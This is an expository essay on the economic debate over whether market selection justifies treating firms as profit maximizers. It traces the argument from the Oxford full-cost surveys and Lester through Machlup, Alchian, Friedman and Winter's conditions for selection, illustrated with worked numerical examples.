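# Does Market Selection Justify Treating Firms as Profit Maximizers?

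## Profit maximization and the dispute over whether firms do it

Profit maximization is the assumption that a firm chooses whichever available action yields the highest profit. Most of the economic theory of prices, output and employment rests on it. Winter (2016) points out in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that textbooks treat a firm of any size as one rational person with a single aim. This leaves out how people inside the firm actually reach decisions. Economists have known since at least the 1930s that managers describe their work quite differently.

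A common reply, known as the selection argument, is that competition eventually leaves only firms that behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers think they are doing. Profitable firms survive and expand while loss-making firms shrink or close, a process called market selection. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 gave the argument its best-known forms, and in the 1960s Winter began to work out when it holds.

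### The profit-maximizing condition

Suppose a workshop makes tables, paying 300 a week in rent and 60 per table in wood and wages. It can sell one table a week at 190, two at 180 each, three at 170 each and so on, so each extra table sold lowers the price of all of them by 10.

| Tables per week | Price | Revenue | Revenue added by the last table | Cost added by the last table | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
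| 5 | 150 | 750 | 110 | 60 | 150 |
| 6 | 140 | 840 | 90 | 60 | 180 |
| 7 | 130 | 910 | 70 | 60 | 190 |
| 8 | 120 | 960 | 50 | 60 | 180 |
| 9 | 110 | 990 | 30 | 60 | 150 |

The seventh table sells for 130 but adds only 70 to revenue, because the other six then sell for 10 less each. That is more than the 60 it costs to make. The eighth would add 50 and also cost 60, so the workshop makes the most profit by producing seven.

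Economists call the revenue from one more unit marginal revenue and the cost of one more unit marginal cost. A firm maximizes profit by expanding output until the two are equal, and analyzing firms this way is called marginalism. If the workshop could vary its output continuously, revenue from q tables would be 200q − 10q², marginal revenue would be 200 − 20q, and setting that equal to the marginal cost of 60 gives q = 7. When a firm is one of very many selling the same thing, its own output does not move the price, so its marginal revenue is just the price, and it expands until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for.

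Economists use the condition, first of all, to make predictions. Suppose wages rise and a table now costs 80 to make. The best plan becomes six tables at 140, so the price rises by half of the cost increase and the workshop needs less labor. A tax of 20 on each table has the same effect. But if the landlord raises the rent from 300 to 400, the owner should change nothing, because profit falls by 100 at every level of output and seven tables is still the best choice. An economist can work this out without meeting the owner, and can usually predict the direction of the change without knowing the exact figures.

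The assumption also supports conclusions about efficiency. In a competitive equilibrium, firms take prices as given and maximize profit, and supply equals demand in every market. The price of a table then equals the cost of the wood and labor in the last one made, so anyone willing to pay what a table costs to produce gets one. Under some further conditions, such as no pollution and buyers who know what they are buying, no rearrangement of production could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Much of the case for leaving prices to the market depends on this result. The proof assumes that firms maximize profit, so it does not apply to firms that price out of habit or waste their materials.

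### What businessmen told the economists

The Oxford Economists' Research Group, formed in 1936, investigated how firms behave by interviewing businessmen. *The Marshallian Tradition of Industrial Economics in Oxford* (Arena 2008) describes how members sent each man questions in advance, then interviewed him for an evening under a promise of complete confidentiality. Two of the group's economists, R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch, published findings from 38 firms in 1939. Typically, a company estimated its average cost at some "normal" level of output, including rent and other overheads, and added a percentage margin (Mongin 1997, *The Marginalist Controversy*). Hall and Hitch called this "full cost" pricing. They described it as a rule of thumb that could maximize profit only by accident, and justified it by arguing that producers cannot know their demand or marginal revenue curves.

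Suppose the owner of the table workshop follows such a rule and regards ten tables a week as normal. Average cost is then 60 plus 30 of rent, or 90, and adding a third makes the price 120. At that price the workshop sells eight tables and makes a profit of 180, which is 10 short of the maximum. If the rent rises to 400, the owner raises the price to about 133, while a maximizer would leave it unchanged. If instead demand weakens, so that any given number of tables sells for 20 less apiece, a maximizer would cut the price from 130 to 120. The rule-follower keeps charging 120, which is now the profit-maximizing price.

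Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, saw the full-cost principle as a challenge to both the tenet that prices depend on demand as well as cost and the tenet that the rational way to set a price is to equate marginal revenue with marginal cost. But Hall and Hitch reported that a few businessmen might charge more than full cost when demand was exceptionally high, and that a larger number might charge less in a deep slump.

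Thirty-eight firms is a small and, as Mongin notes, unrepresentative sample, but the basic observation has held up. Among the price setters in a survey of more than 14,000 European firms, Altomonte (2015) found that roughly 75% set prices as a markup on total costs and 25% as a markup on variable or marginal costs.

Richard Lester, an American economist, came to similar doubts by way of wages. A minimum wage introduced in the southern United States around 1940 had raised labor costs there relative to the North, and yet employment in some of the affected industries grew more in the South. In Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, the target was the theory that should have predicted the opposite. Mongin summarizes the questionnaire Lester sent to companies about how they respond when their relative costs rise. Their most frequent responses were,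 in order:

1. increase production efficiency
2. bring in labor-saving devices
3. make more effort to sell
4. change the price or quality of the product
5. reduce output and employment

The textbook response came last. Lester also drew attention to the response at the top of the list, which was to become more efficient. A firm that can do this when wages rise was presumably forgoing profit before.

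This evidence is weaker than it looks. Growing demand for southern goods in the same years could have hidden job losses from the higher wage, and installing labor-saving machinery economizes on labor, as the theory predicts. But the finding about efficiency is hard to reconcile with profit maximization if that literally means earning "the highest profit among all feasible actions."

### Machlup's reply

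Fritz Machlup, an economist who had helped run his father's cardboard business, replied to Hall, Hitch and Lester in 1946. He distrusted questionnaires because he thought they produced unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers. He also argued that the findings counted only against the simplest textbook model, short-run maximization under perfect competition, and that other marginalist models could accommodate them. For example, a shared markup formula might help members of a cartel coordinate their prices.

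Machlup's best-remembered point was about overtaking on a highway. A theory of when drivers overtake would have to include the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available, but no driver computes any of this. An actual driver "sizes up" the situation and goes ahead, as Machlup (1967) put it in *Theories of the Firm*, looking back on the dispute. Likewise, the theory of marginal revenue can be useful even if businessmen don't estimate marginal revenue. He complained that readers had missed the other half of the analogy. When fog comes down, the theory can predict that traffic will slow and accidents will become more frequent, but not that any particular driver will slow down. With only a few cars on the road, even the prediction about traffic may fail.

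Machlup used the assumption of profit maximization to work out how firms in general react to a change in demand or cost, a point Connell (2007) also stresses in *Fritz Machlup's Methodology and The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. Machlup's use of the assumption answers the complaint that managers do not make the calculations the theory describes. It is a much weaker reply to Lester because, as Mongin objects, the critics were largely testing predictions of this kind. Whether employment falls when wages rise, for example, is a question about how firms in general react to a change in cost.

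Accounts differ on who won. According to Mongin, most American economists considered the matter settled in favor of marginalism after a 1953 conference. Heflebower presented evidence there that markups moved up and down with the business cycle, which suggested that demand did affect prices. Mongin thinks this test was too easy. The theory also gives an exact formula, (P − MC)/P = 1/e, where P is price, MC is marginal cost and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one percent. The table workshop satisfies it at its best price, where (P − MC)/P is 70/130, or about 0.54, and e is about 1.86. Heflebower could have tried the formula on real firms but did not. Machlup himself called the result a draw, with marginalism still dominant in the textbooks while the journals kept reporting research on alternatives. Fifty years later, Winter remarked that in some circles it was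 still disreputable even to ask whether firms maximize profits.

### The ingredients of selection

Drivers who misjudge a gap crash, or at least frighten themselves, which helps explain why most drivers are competent. Machlup's traffic analogy gives no comparable reason why businessmen's judgments should bring them close to maximum profit. He would not have looked for one in biology, since, as Connell notes, he criticized evolutionary explanations in economics that leave out what people know, want and expect. His defense is often grouped with Friedman's, but Langlois (2006), in *Machlup, Fritz (1902-1983)*, considers its philosophical basis quite different.

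Roy Harrod, a member of the Oxford group, had already suggested a reason in 1939. In a passage quoted at the start of HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, he compared new business procedures to mutations in nature. He argued that some procedures replace others because they lead to better results, even if nobody can show that they are rational. They may have begun by accident, but "it would not be by accident that they are still used". Economists should therefore treat widely used procedures with some respect.

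Selection has three requirements, in markets as in nature. There must be variety, or there is nothing to select from. The traits that vary must persist, or success this year would not help predict conduct next year. And those traits must affect survival or growth.

Firms vary in how they do things. A decision rule is a firm's standing way of turning market conditions into actions, such as the workshop's "average cost plus a third." Other workshops may add a tenth, or copy the price of the largest seller in town. These differences persist because firms mostly keep doing what they did before. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called any regular, persistent pattern of behavior in a firm a routine, including decision rules, how it trains apprentices, and when it replaces a saw. The counterpart of survival and reproduction is that profitable firms stay open and expand, while unprofitable ones contract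 or close.

Together, these can change an industry even if no firm changes its behavior. Suppose half of all tables come from workshops with one pricing rule and half from workshops with another, and the first group grows by 10% a year while the second shrinks by 5% because of their rules. After ten years the growing group makes about 81% of the tables. The average price has moved toward that group's price, though no owner has learned anything or switched rules. The shift stops if any one ingredient is missing. If the rules are identical, one group's growth doesn't change the average price. If owners pick a new rule at random every January, the workshops that grew last year are no more likely than others to grow this year. And if owners spend their profits on themselves instead of on expansion, each group's share stays at one half.

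The example also doesn't show that the winning rule maximizes profit, only that it did better than the one other rule around. The selection argument has to close that gap. This is harder than defending Machlup's drivers, because it requires working out whether the assumption of profit maximization can be right about whole markets over time even if it is wrong about how managers think.

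## What Alchian and Friedman argued

Armen Alchian thought that Lester and Machlup were arguing about the wrong thing. He told his students that economists could use the theory whether or not businessmen think in terms of marginal cost. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) reports that he considered this too obvious to publish until a colleague, Stephen Enke, urged him to write it down. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* appeared in 1950. Three years later Milton Friedman used a similar argument to reach a stronger conclusion.

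### Choosing without knowing the outcome

Suppose the owner of the table workshop is choosing between two designs. The usual one will earn between 150 and 230 a week, depending on demand. A new one is equally likely to earn 600 or lose 100. Telling the owner to maximize profit doesn't help, because the new design could earn more or less than the usual one, and the owner may learn which only at the end of the season.

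Alchian credited this point to the economist Gerhard Tintner. Each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and when the spreads overlap, no action is certain to earn the most. The owner can still prefer one spread to another. The new design earns 250 on average, more than the old one can earn even in a good week. But ranking the designs by their averages ignores the risk of losing 100, and the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine how much weight to give that risk. Friedman later accepted the point in a footnote and wrote of "expected returns" instead of profits.

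Alchian had encountered the problem in practice. In the late 1940s, at RAND, a research organization funded by the US Air Force, he tested the formulas contractors used to predict how much labor an airplane would take. Levallois reports that the predictions for a run of 1,000 planes were off by 25 percent on average. If the estimated costs of two programs differ by less than that, a planner cannot reliably say which is cheaper.

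### Survival takes a profit, not the highest profit

A firm that takes in more than it spends can survive without solving this problem, whatever its owner's reasoning. Alchian wrote, "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." The full-cost workshop, which makes 180 a week instead of 190, easily meets this standard.

How far a firm can fall short of maximum profit and still survive depends on its rivals. Alchian compared competition to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. If the workshop's neighbors learn to make tables for 40 instead of 60 and cut their prices, its profit of 180 may turn into a loss. If they don't, the owner can go on forgoing 10 a week indefinitely. Some economists would reply that under perfect competition, making a profit is the same as making the maximum profit. Alchian thought this reply obscured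 an important difference by relying on a very implausible assumption.

He then asked what an economist could predict if nobody had any foresight. In his example, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be once the tanks run dry, even though no traveler chose with foresight. If the gas supplies move to another road, some of the travelers stranded there can start moving again, so the pattern of traffic changes without anyone changing route. The prediction requires that the travelers spread out enough for somebody to be on the right road.

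The same reasoning gave Alchian an answer to Lester's questionnaire evidence. Suppose half of all tables are made in hand workshops and half in mechanized ones. Hand workshops use four hours of labor per table and spend 10 on other inputs, while mechanized workshops use two hours and spend 32. At a wage of 10 an hour, a table costs 50 to make by hand and 52 by machine. At a wage of 15, it costs 70 by hand and 62 by machine. Every owner may truthfully tell Lester that the higher wage didn't change how he makes tables. But because the mechanized workshops now have lower costs, they will tend to expand while the hand workshops contract. If the hand workshops' share falls to a quarter, the industry's average labor per table falls from three hours to two and a half. So asking owners whether they adjust to wages cannot show whether the industry does.

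### How long luck can last

Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to argue that luck alone could account for lasting success, such as old firms and inherited fortunes. In the example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. Alchian reported that after ten years a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing. After a thousand years, with the players' heirs doing the tossing, a dozen or so would remain.

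Alchian's figures are a little high but about the right size. The chance that a pair never draws level in 2n tosses is approximately 1/√(πn). Ten years of eight-hour days, with no days off, comes to about 105 million tosses, so n is about 52.6 million and the chance is about 1 in 12,850. That leaves about 78 of a million pairs. A thousand years is a hundred times as long, which makes the chance ten times smaller and leaves about eight pairs.

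The formula also implies that the longer a pair has been playing, the less likely it is to stop in the next year, which Alchian did not mention. About 29% of the pairs still playing after one year stop during the second year, but fewer than 5% of those still playing after ten years stop during the eleventh. Someone watching might conclude that the pairs were getting better at the game, although they are only tossing coins.

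A firm's survival for a hundred years is therefore not enough to establish whether its owners were skillful. One would also have to know how many firms started out, and how large and frequent their gambles were. Alchian even suggested that there might be fewer old firms than chance alone would produce. He used the coin game to show that long survival does not rule out luck, not to describe how business works.

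### Imitation, trial and error, and the grasshopper

Alchian first showed what selection could do even if people had no foresight. He did not believe that owners act at random, so he added two ways in which people adapt.

Alchian argued that one way firms adapt is by imitation. Owners who can't work out the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He gave conventional markups as an example, so on his account the "full cost" pricing that Hall and Hitch found may reflect what once worked for some firm. People also copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes turn out to be improvements that others copy.

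Alchian also considered trial and error, which economists had often taken to lead firms to maximum profit. He pointed out that this requires the owner to be able to tell whether each trial was a success, and every step on the way to the best position to be an improvement. He compared the owner to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down.

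The table workshop can get stuck in this way. It makes seven tables a week at a profit of 190. Suppose it could rent a machine for 300 a week that cuts the cost of each table from 60 to 20.

| Change tried | Price | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| None (seven tables, no machine) | 130 | 190 |
| Make nine tables, no machine | 110 | 150 |
| Rent the machine, still make seven tables | 130 | 170 |
| Rent the machine and make nine tables | 110 | 210 |

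Even in an unchanging market, an owner who tries one change at a time will reject both and never find out that together they would add 20 a week. If demand shifts between trials, the owner also can't tell whether the machine or the market caused the change in profit. Alchian wrote that a firm in a changing environment learns only whether its results are tolerable. He concluded that success comes from many firms trying many things, not from any one firm's search.

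Alchian did think that selection could move an industry's typical firm toward the best practice. But he warned against assuming that it gets there, because "What really counts is the various actions actually tried." Markets choose among those actions, and the best one may not be among them. He thought economists might be going too far in arguing that firms' actions converge on what perfect foresight would have recommended. He also saw that this affected predictions. An economist can predict the effect of a tax or a minimum wage more confidently if firms were close to the optimum beforehand. Lester's companies most often responded to higher costs by becoming more efficient, so they may not have been very close.

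Some later readers have overstated Alchian's claim. Levallois reads him as concluding that, given enough time, industries would tend to consist only of maximizing firms. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, are closer to the text when they say that, in Alchian's view, firms cannot operate as rational profit maximizers. But they also argue that when apparent defects such as excessive bureaucracy persist in profitable firms, this is strong evidence that these features make firms relatively efficient. Borel's example is a reason for caution. A feature can persist because the firms that have it were lucky, or because no rival has tried doing without it.

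### Friedman's two defenses

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, mainly argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions hold for the things it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions describe the world accurately. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. We learn which objects it works for by dropping them, not by measuring the air pressure. He thought asking businessmen how they set prices was about as useful as asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.

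Friedman then applied this idea to trees, hypothesizing that leaves grow as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, given where its neighbors are. This correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. The prediction holds even though leaves don't try to do anything, because they grow better where there is more sun.

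Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the mathematics of angles and could do it in his head. We believe this because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow get much the same results. Friedman thought it was a short step from there to saying that firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and set marginal revenue equal to marginal cost. His reason was natural selection. He said the cause of a firm's behavior could be "anything at all," including habit and random chance. A business whose behavior happens to agree with maximizing returns prospers and expands, while one whose behavior doesn't tends to lose resources and can survive only with outside money.

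Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximize profit in two ways. He argued that it doesn't matter whether they do, as long as predictions based on the assumption succeed. He also argued that firms do behave like maximizers, because the market removes those that don't. This second argument is a factual claim that may be false. It can't be excused as Friedman excuses unrealistic assumptions, because he presents it as evidence for the hypothesis. If firms that fall short of maximum profit don't shrink or close, that evidence is gone, although the hypothesis might still predict well for some other reason.

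Friedman's factual claim has an obvious problem as stated, because a firm that earns less than the maximum does not necessarily lose resources. The full-cost workshop earns 10 less than the maximum each week and still has 180 to spend on expansion. Friedman's claim would be true if the highest possible profit were zero, since any mistake would then mean a loss. That can happen if rivals keep entering and expanding until the price only just covers the lowest possible cost, but enough firms must already have found that lowest cost. The billiard analogy is misleading for the same reason. Players come to be called experts by beating other good players, whereas a firm can stay in business by covering its costs.

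Friedman considered the theory's record of successful predictions more important than selection. He admitted that this evidence was "extremely hard to document" because it was scattered through many studies of other questions. He also noted that Lester had offered evidence against the theory's predictions, from German employment policy and American minimum wages. By Friedman's own standard this evidence mattered most, but he noted that only one of the replies to Lester he listed, a short comment by George Stigler, referred to it.

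Friedman's cigarette example shows that an assumption can work for one question and fail for another about the same firms. He expected that treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors would correctly predict how a higher tax affects retail prices. The same assumption fails for price controls in the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have cut production. Cigarette production in fact rose substantially, which he attributed to each company's wish to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand. Correctly predicting the effect of a tax therefore does not establish that firms maximize profit in general, or that a market is efficient.

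### Four claims

People who appeal to market selection may have any of four claims in mind.

| Name | Claim | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival claim | Survivors are the firms that make non-negative profits | Alchian, Enke, Friedman |
| Prediction claim | Economists can predict which way an industry will change without assuming that any firm optimizes | Alchian |
| Maximizer claim | In the long run the surviving firms behave as profit maximizers would | Enke, where competition is strong; Friedman, in "a wide range of circumstances" |
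| Equilibrium claim | In the long run the whole market looks like the textbook equilibrium of maximizing firms | None of them argued for it from selection, though Friedman assumed it for some problems |

Enke (1951) had encouraged his colleague Alchian, but went further than him in *On maximizing profits*. He argued that if firms compete actively for long enough, only those that have come close to the best policy, by skill or by luck, will survive. Economists could then predict what happens to the industry as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit. Alchian's predictions don't require survivors to be close to the best policy. In the example of the hand and mechanized workshops, the prediction that labor per table will fall rests on comparing two kinds of workshop that already exist, neither of which has to be the best possible. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*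 similarly describes Alchian's argument as much milder than Friedman's because it implies only relatively superior outcomes.

The equilibrium claim is stronger still. Suppose that the table workshop is the only one in town and has found its most profitable plan, which is to make seven tables and charge 130 for each. The maximizer claim is true of this market, since its only firm maximizes profit. But the price is more than twice the 60 that another table costs to make, so people who would pay 100 go without, and the efficiency result for competitive markets does not apply. An economist who wants to conclude from selection that markets are efficient therefore needs evidence for the equilibrium claim, not just for the other three.

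### What budget limits can explain without maximization

In a well-known work from 1962, the economist Gary Becker argued that demand for a good would fall when its price rose even if consumers were irrational. Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that a higher relative price puts some purchases that people could previously afford out of reach, so in the aggregate they buy less.

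Suppose each household has 120 to spend and spends a random share of it on bread, with every share equally likely. The average household spends half, which buys 30 loaves when bread costs 2 a loaf and 20 when it costs 3. Part of this drop would remain even if households were compensated for the higher price. If each received an extra 30, enough for the average household to go on buying what it bought before, average purchases would still fall to 25 loaves. Becker extended the argument to firms, which cannot make losses forever.

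The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not really eliminated rationality, because Becker assumed that consumers take prices as given. If everybody takes the price of bread as given, it is hard to explain how the price rose from 2 to 3. Somebody has to notice that bread is short and that customers would pay more. Becker's argument works for consumers' responses to a price change but leaves out the people who change prices.

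In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) ran a double auction, in which buyers make bids and sellers make offers at the same time. They replaced the human traders with computer programs that chose their bids and offers at random. Some programs had no limits, while others faced a budget constraint, so that a buyer could never pay more than the item was worth to it and a seller could never accept less than its cost. With the constraint, the market achieved close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade. LiCalzi et al. note that human subjects achieve similar results in the laboratory.

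A small example shows why stopping traders from losing money has such a large effect. One buyer values a table at 200 and another at 110, while one seller can make it for 60 and another for 150. The largest possible gain is 140, from a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller. Traders who refuse to lose money may reach it by chance. Otherwise the first buyer trades with the second seller and the second buyer with the first seller, for a gain of 50 per trade. Even with bad choices, then, they get at least 100 out of 140, or 71%. Traders who will accept losses and keep going until everyone has traded always gain 100 in total, because together the tables are worth 310 to the buyers and cost 210 to make.

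Critics have objected that refusing to trade at a loss is already a form of individual rationality, and that the auction doesn't impose it. Some also dispute that prices in the simulations converge on the equilibrium price. Even if one accepts the efficiency result, it concerns who trades with whom. The experimenters assigned each seller its cost, so the experiment cannot show whether competition would make sellers find cheaper ways to produce. It supports something like Alchian's claim that a market can produce orderly results without clever participants, but not the claim that firms end up behaving like maximizers.

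### Objections from Penrose and Koopmans

The economist Edith Penrose criticized Alchian in 1952 for relying on biology. Organisms don't decide how to behave, but the people who run firms do, and she thought a theory of the firm had to include their decisions and their search for profit. Penrose also thought, as Levallois notes in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, that comparing business to nature surrounded the growth of firms with "an aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she cited John D. Rockefeller, who had described the growth of a large business as the survival of the fittest.

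Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added only because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. He had also said in the original paper that he was not denying that people act on purpose. This answers Penrose's complaint about biology, but part of her objection survives without the biology, because selection works only if profitable firms expand, and a firm expands only if somebody decides that it should. Late in life Penrose became much friendlier to evolutionary thinking in economics.

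Tjalling Koopmans made a different objection to Friedman in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957). He argued that if economists believe in profit maximization because of selection, their theory should start from selection itself. Selection leads to maximization only in certain circumstances, and a theory that starts from maximization doesn't specify them.

Friedman's own example of the leaves counts against one reply he could have made, that "firms maximize" is a simpler assumption that predicts well enough. He preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow to the hypothesis that leaves seek sunlight, because the explanation belongs to a theory that applies to more cases. A corresponding theory of firms would describe how they stay the same, grow and close, and economists could use it to work out whether the survivors maximize profit. Winter began to build such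 a theory in the 1960s.

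## Winter's conditions for selection to favor profit maximizers

Friedman described natural selection among businesses in a few sentences. In his Yale doctoral dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Winter set out to model this process and find out what it requires. He recalled in 2016 that he had used simple mathematical models of an industry evolving over time, and that whether Friedman's conclusion held depended on several issues Friedman had not mentioned.

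In 1971, Winter published a proof that selection can lead an industry to competitive equilibrium, and in 1982 he and Richard Nelson published a book on how industries evolve. In *Competition and Selection* (2008), Winter treated the claim that firms must maximize profits to survive as an informal summary of a class of theorems, all of which need strong assumptions.

### Rules and actions

Alchian was willing to suppose that firms act at random. Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, traces an important feature of Winter's model to Penrose's criticism of this idea. Selection takes time, so it can remove a bad way of doing business only if firms keep using it.

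Winter therefore gave each firm a rule and distinguished the rule from the action it leads to. The table workshop's rule is to charge average cost plus a third, and its action is to charge 120. When the rent rises and the owner starts charging 133, the action changes but the rule doesn't.

Because profits depend on actions, two firms that follow different rules but take the same action in present conditions earn the same profit and grow at the same rate, even if they would act differently in other conditions.

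In a hypothetical industry, each machine makes one unit a year. Running a machine costs 0.8 a year in labor and materials, and owning it costs another 0.2 whether it runs or not. The 0.2 includes the return that the owner's money could earn elsewhere, so an owner who breaks even has no reason to leave. The price is 3 − Q/50, where Q is the industry's total output. No single firm is large enough to affect the price noticeably.

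If the industry makes 90 units, the price is 1.2. Firms earn 0.2 on each unit and buy more machines. If it makes 110, the price is 0.8. Firms lose 0.2 on each unit and let machines wear out. At 100 units, the price is 1.0 and firms break even, so they neither expand nor contract. Winter called such a state a selection equilibrium.

Tokumaru reproduces a case from the 1964 essay in which firms with three different rules all break even at the same price. Only one of the rules maximizes profit in general. The other two happen to give the profit-maximizing action at that price, so selection does not remove the firms that follow them. This is a problem for Friedman even if selection works perfectly and has enough time.

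### Five conditions

Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes Winter's essay as an attempt to identify when selection could favor maximizers. Most of what Winter and his commentators have found falls under five conditions.

1. Variety. Some firm must actually follow the maximizing rule. In the 1964 model, as Tokumaru presents it, some firms do so by assumption. The condition fails if, for example, no table workshop ever rents the machine and makes nine tables a week. Then nobody earns the extra 20 a week, and there is no such firm for selection to favor.

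2. Persistence. Firms must keep their rules, and neither expansion nor entry may scramble them. Tokumaru quotes Winter's remark from 1975 that if one generation's characteristics had no causal link to the next, there "could be no natural selection and no evolution". Suppose a well-run workshop opens a second branch, and the new manager copies the prices of the shop next door. The firm has grown, but its rule hasn't spread.

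3. Growth. Higher profit must lead to expansion. The firms in the 1964 model reinvest their profits and shrink when they make losses. This fails if the owner of the best workshop in town spends the profits on a boat, while a rich parent company pays the losses of the worst. The economists Blume and Easley later proved that only maximizers survive in a model where firms grow by reinvesting profits, but found that the market need not reach competitive equilibrium.

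4. Stable ranking. The best rule must stay the best as firms grow and as their growth changes prices. Tokumaru finds the point about prices in the 1964 essay. A similar problem arises with size, since an owner who personally inspects every table may run the best workshop in town at seven tables a week and the worst at seventy.

5. Stable environment. Conditions must last long enough for selection to work, and selection tests only the responses to conditions that have occurred. According to Tokumaru, the 1964 essay argues that firms with the two lucky rules would disappear only if conditions changed radically and then stayed changed for long enough. A workshop that would respond badly to a slump can do as well as any other until there is one.

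The conditions on variety, persistence and ranking are harder to satisfy than they look.

A firm succeeds or fails as a whole, so selection doesn't act separately on each thing it does. Tokumaru cites a 1991 essay in which Winter argued that an excellent solution to one part of a firm's problem can make up for blunders elsewhere. Suppose a workshop finds a cheap supplier and can make tables for 50 instead of 60, but it makes too many, selling nine a week at 110 for a profit of 240. A rival that pays 60 and chooses its output perfectly makes 190. The first workshop would make 260 if it produced only seven or eight tables, but it will outgrow its rival anyway. If other owners then copy everything it does, they will overproduce too. For selection to remove the mistake, some firm has to combine the cheap supplier with the right output.

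Entry can keep poor rules common even when selection against them is strong. Suppose 2% of firms with a good rule close each year, as do 10% of firms with a bad one. A new firm replaces each one that closes, and four out of five newcomers use the bad rule, perhaps because people new to the business tend to think of it. In the long run, 44% of the industry's firms use the bad rule. If 19 out of 20 newcomers use it, the figure is 79%. This fits Tokumaru's summary of Winter's argument, that a less viable type of firm can dominate if enough of them enter. Newcomers are usually small, so the bad rule's share of output may be much lower than its share of firms.

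As successful firms grow, they can change the prices at which they buy and sell, and this can change which rule does best. The hand workshops use four hours of labor per table and the mechanized ones use two. Hand workshops have lower costs when the wage is below 11, and mechanized ones when it is above 11. Suppose together they make 1,000 tables a week, and the local wage equals the number of hours they hire divided by 300. When each type makes half the tables, the industry hires 3,000 hours and the wage is 10, so hand workshops do better and expand. Because they use more labor per table, their expansion raises the wage. When they make 65% of the tables, the wage reaches 11 and their advantage is gone.

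Both types of workshop now produce at the same cost, and a market of maximizers would settle at the same place. But neither type follows the maximizing rule, which is to use hand labor when the wage is below 11 and machines when it is above. The hand workshops grew because they always use hand labor, which happened to suit the wage at the time, and their growth removed that advantage. If they overshoot because workshops take a year or two to build, the machine workshops will have lower costs, and the advantage may switch again later.

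Penrose made a more pessimistic version of this point. She thought firms deliberately act on their environment to reduce uncertainty, and that economists know very little about the "secondary and tertiary reactions" that eventually determine which firms survive. In Alchian's example, an economist can predict the traffic out of Chicago by knowing which road has gas stations, but this would be much harder if the travelers were building the gas stations themselves.

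### A rule that fails only in a slump

Suppose the industry with 100 machines, where the price is 1.0 and everyone breaks even, has two kinds of firm. Flexible firms stop production when the price is below 0.8, because a unit would then sell for less than it costs to run the machine. Steady firms always produce at capacity. The price has always been well above 0.8, so no firm has ever stopped a machine, and the two kinds have identical accounts.

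Then demand falls, and the price becomes 2.7 − Q/50.

| Situation | Output | Price | Revenue | Running costs | Cost of owning machines | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall, with either rule | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| After the fall, if every firm is flexible | 95 | 0.8 | 76 | 76 | 20 | −20 |
| After the fall, if every firm is steady | 100 | 0.7 | 70 | 80 | 20 | −30 |

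If every firm is flexible, firms stop five machines and the price settles at 0.8. They lose money because they still have to pay for the machines, but they couldn't do any better. Steady firms keep making 100 units and sell them at 0.7, losing an extra 0.1 on each unit.

An economist who assumed maximization would predict that output falls by 5% and the price by 20%. If the survivors are steady firms, output stays the same and the price falls by 30%. Years of fierce competition before the slump would not have made the prediction more reliable, because both rules led to the same action and profit in those years. Friedman thought little of asking businessmen how they set prices, but here the economist could have learned which rule firms followed by asking managers what they would do if the price fell below 0.8, or by reading their instructions to staff.

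The slump itself barely raises the flexible firms' share of the machines, from 2% to 2.01% in this example. Suppose that flexible firms own two of the 100 machines when demand falls. They stop both, the other 98 keep running, and the price is 0.74. Steady firms lose 0.26 per machine, while flexible firms lose only the 0.2 cost of owning one. Suppose also that each group's stock of machines shrinks in proportion to its losses. By the time the steady firms are down to 95 machines, the price is back to 0.8, and both groups lose 0.2 per machine. After that, both shrink at the same rate until 85 machines are left in total, when the price is 1.0 and both groups break even again.

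Selection did very little here because it mostly shrank the industry, and once there were fewer machines, the mistake stopped costing anything. Repeated slumps would have more effect, since the steady firms would fall a little further behind each time, but only until flexible firms owned five of the 100 machines. The flexible firms could then stop enough of their machines to keep the price at 0.8, and the steady firms would do no worse than the flexible ones.

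This limit also helps defenders of the standard theory. When flexible firms hold a twentieth of the machines, the industry makes 95 units at 0.8, exactly as it would if every firm maximized profit. So the claim that firms maximize profit can be badly wrong about this industry even though the textbook prediction of its price and output is right. In the earlier example of the only workshop in town, by contrast, the workshop maximized profit but the market was far from competitive equilibrium. But nothing in the industry's history before the slump ensures that flexible firms hold even that twentieth.

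Tokumaru also describes a 1986 simulation by the economist Ulrich Witt that is less favorable to maximizers. Profit-maximizing firms were the most profitable, but they were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules because they ran close to the ideal scale, with little margin for unexpected changes in demand.

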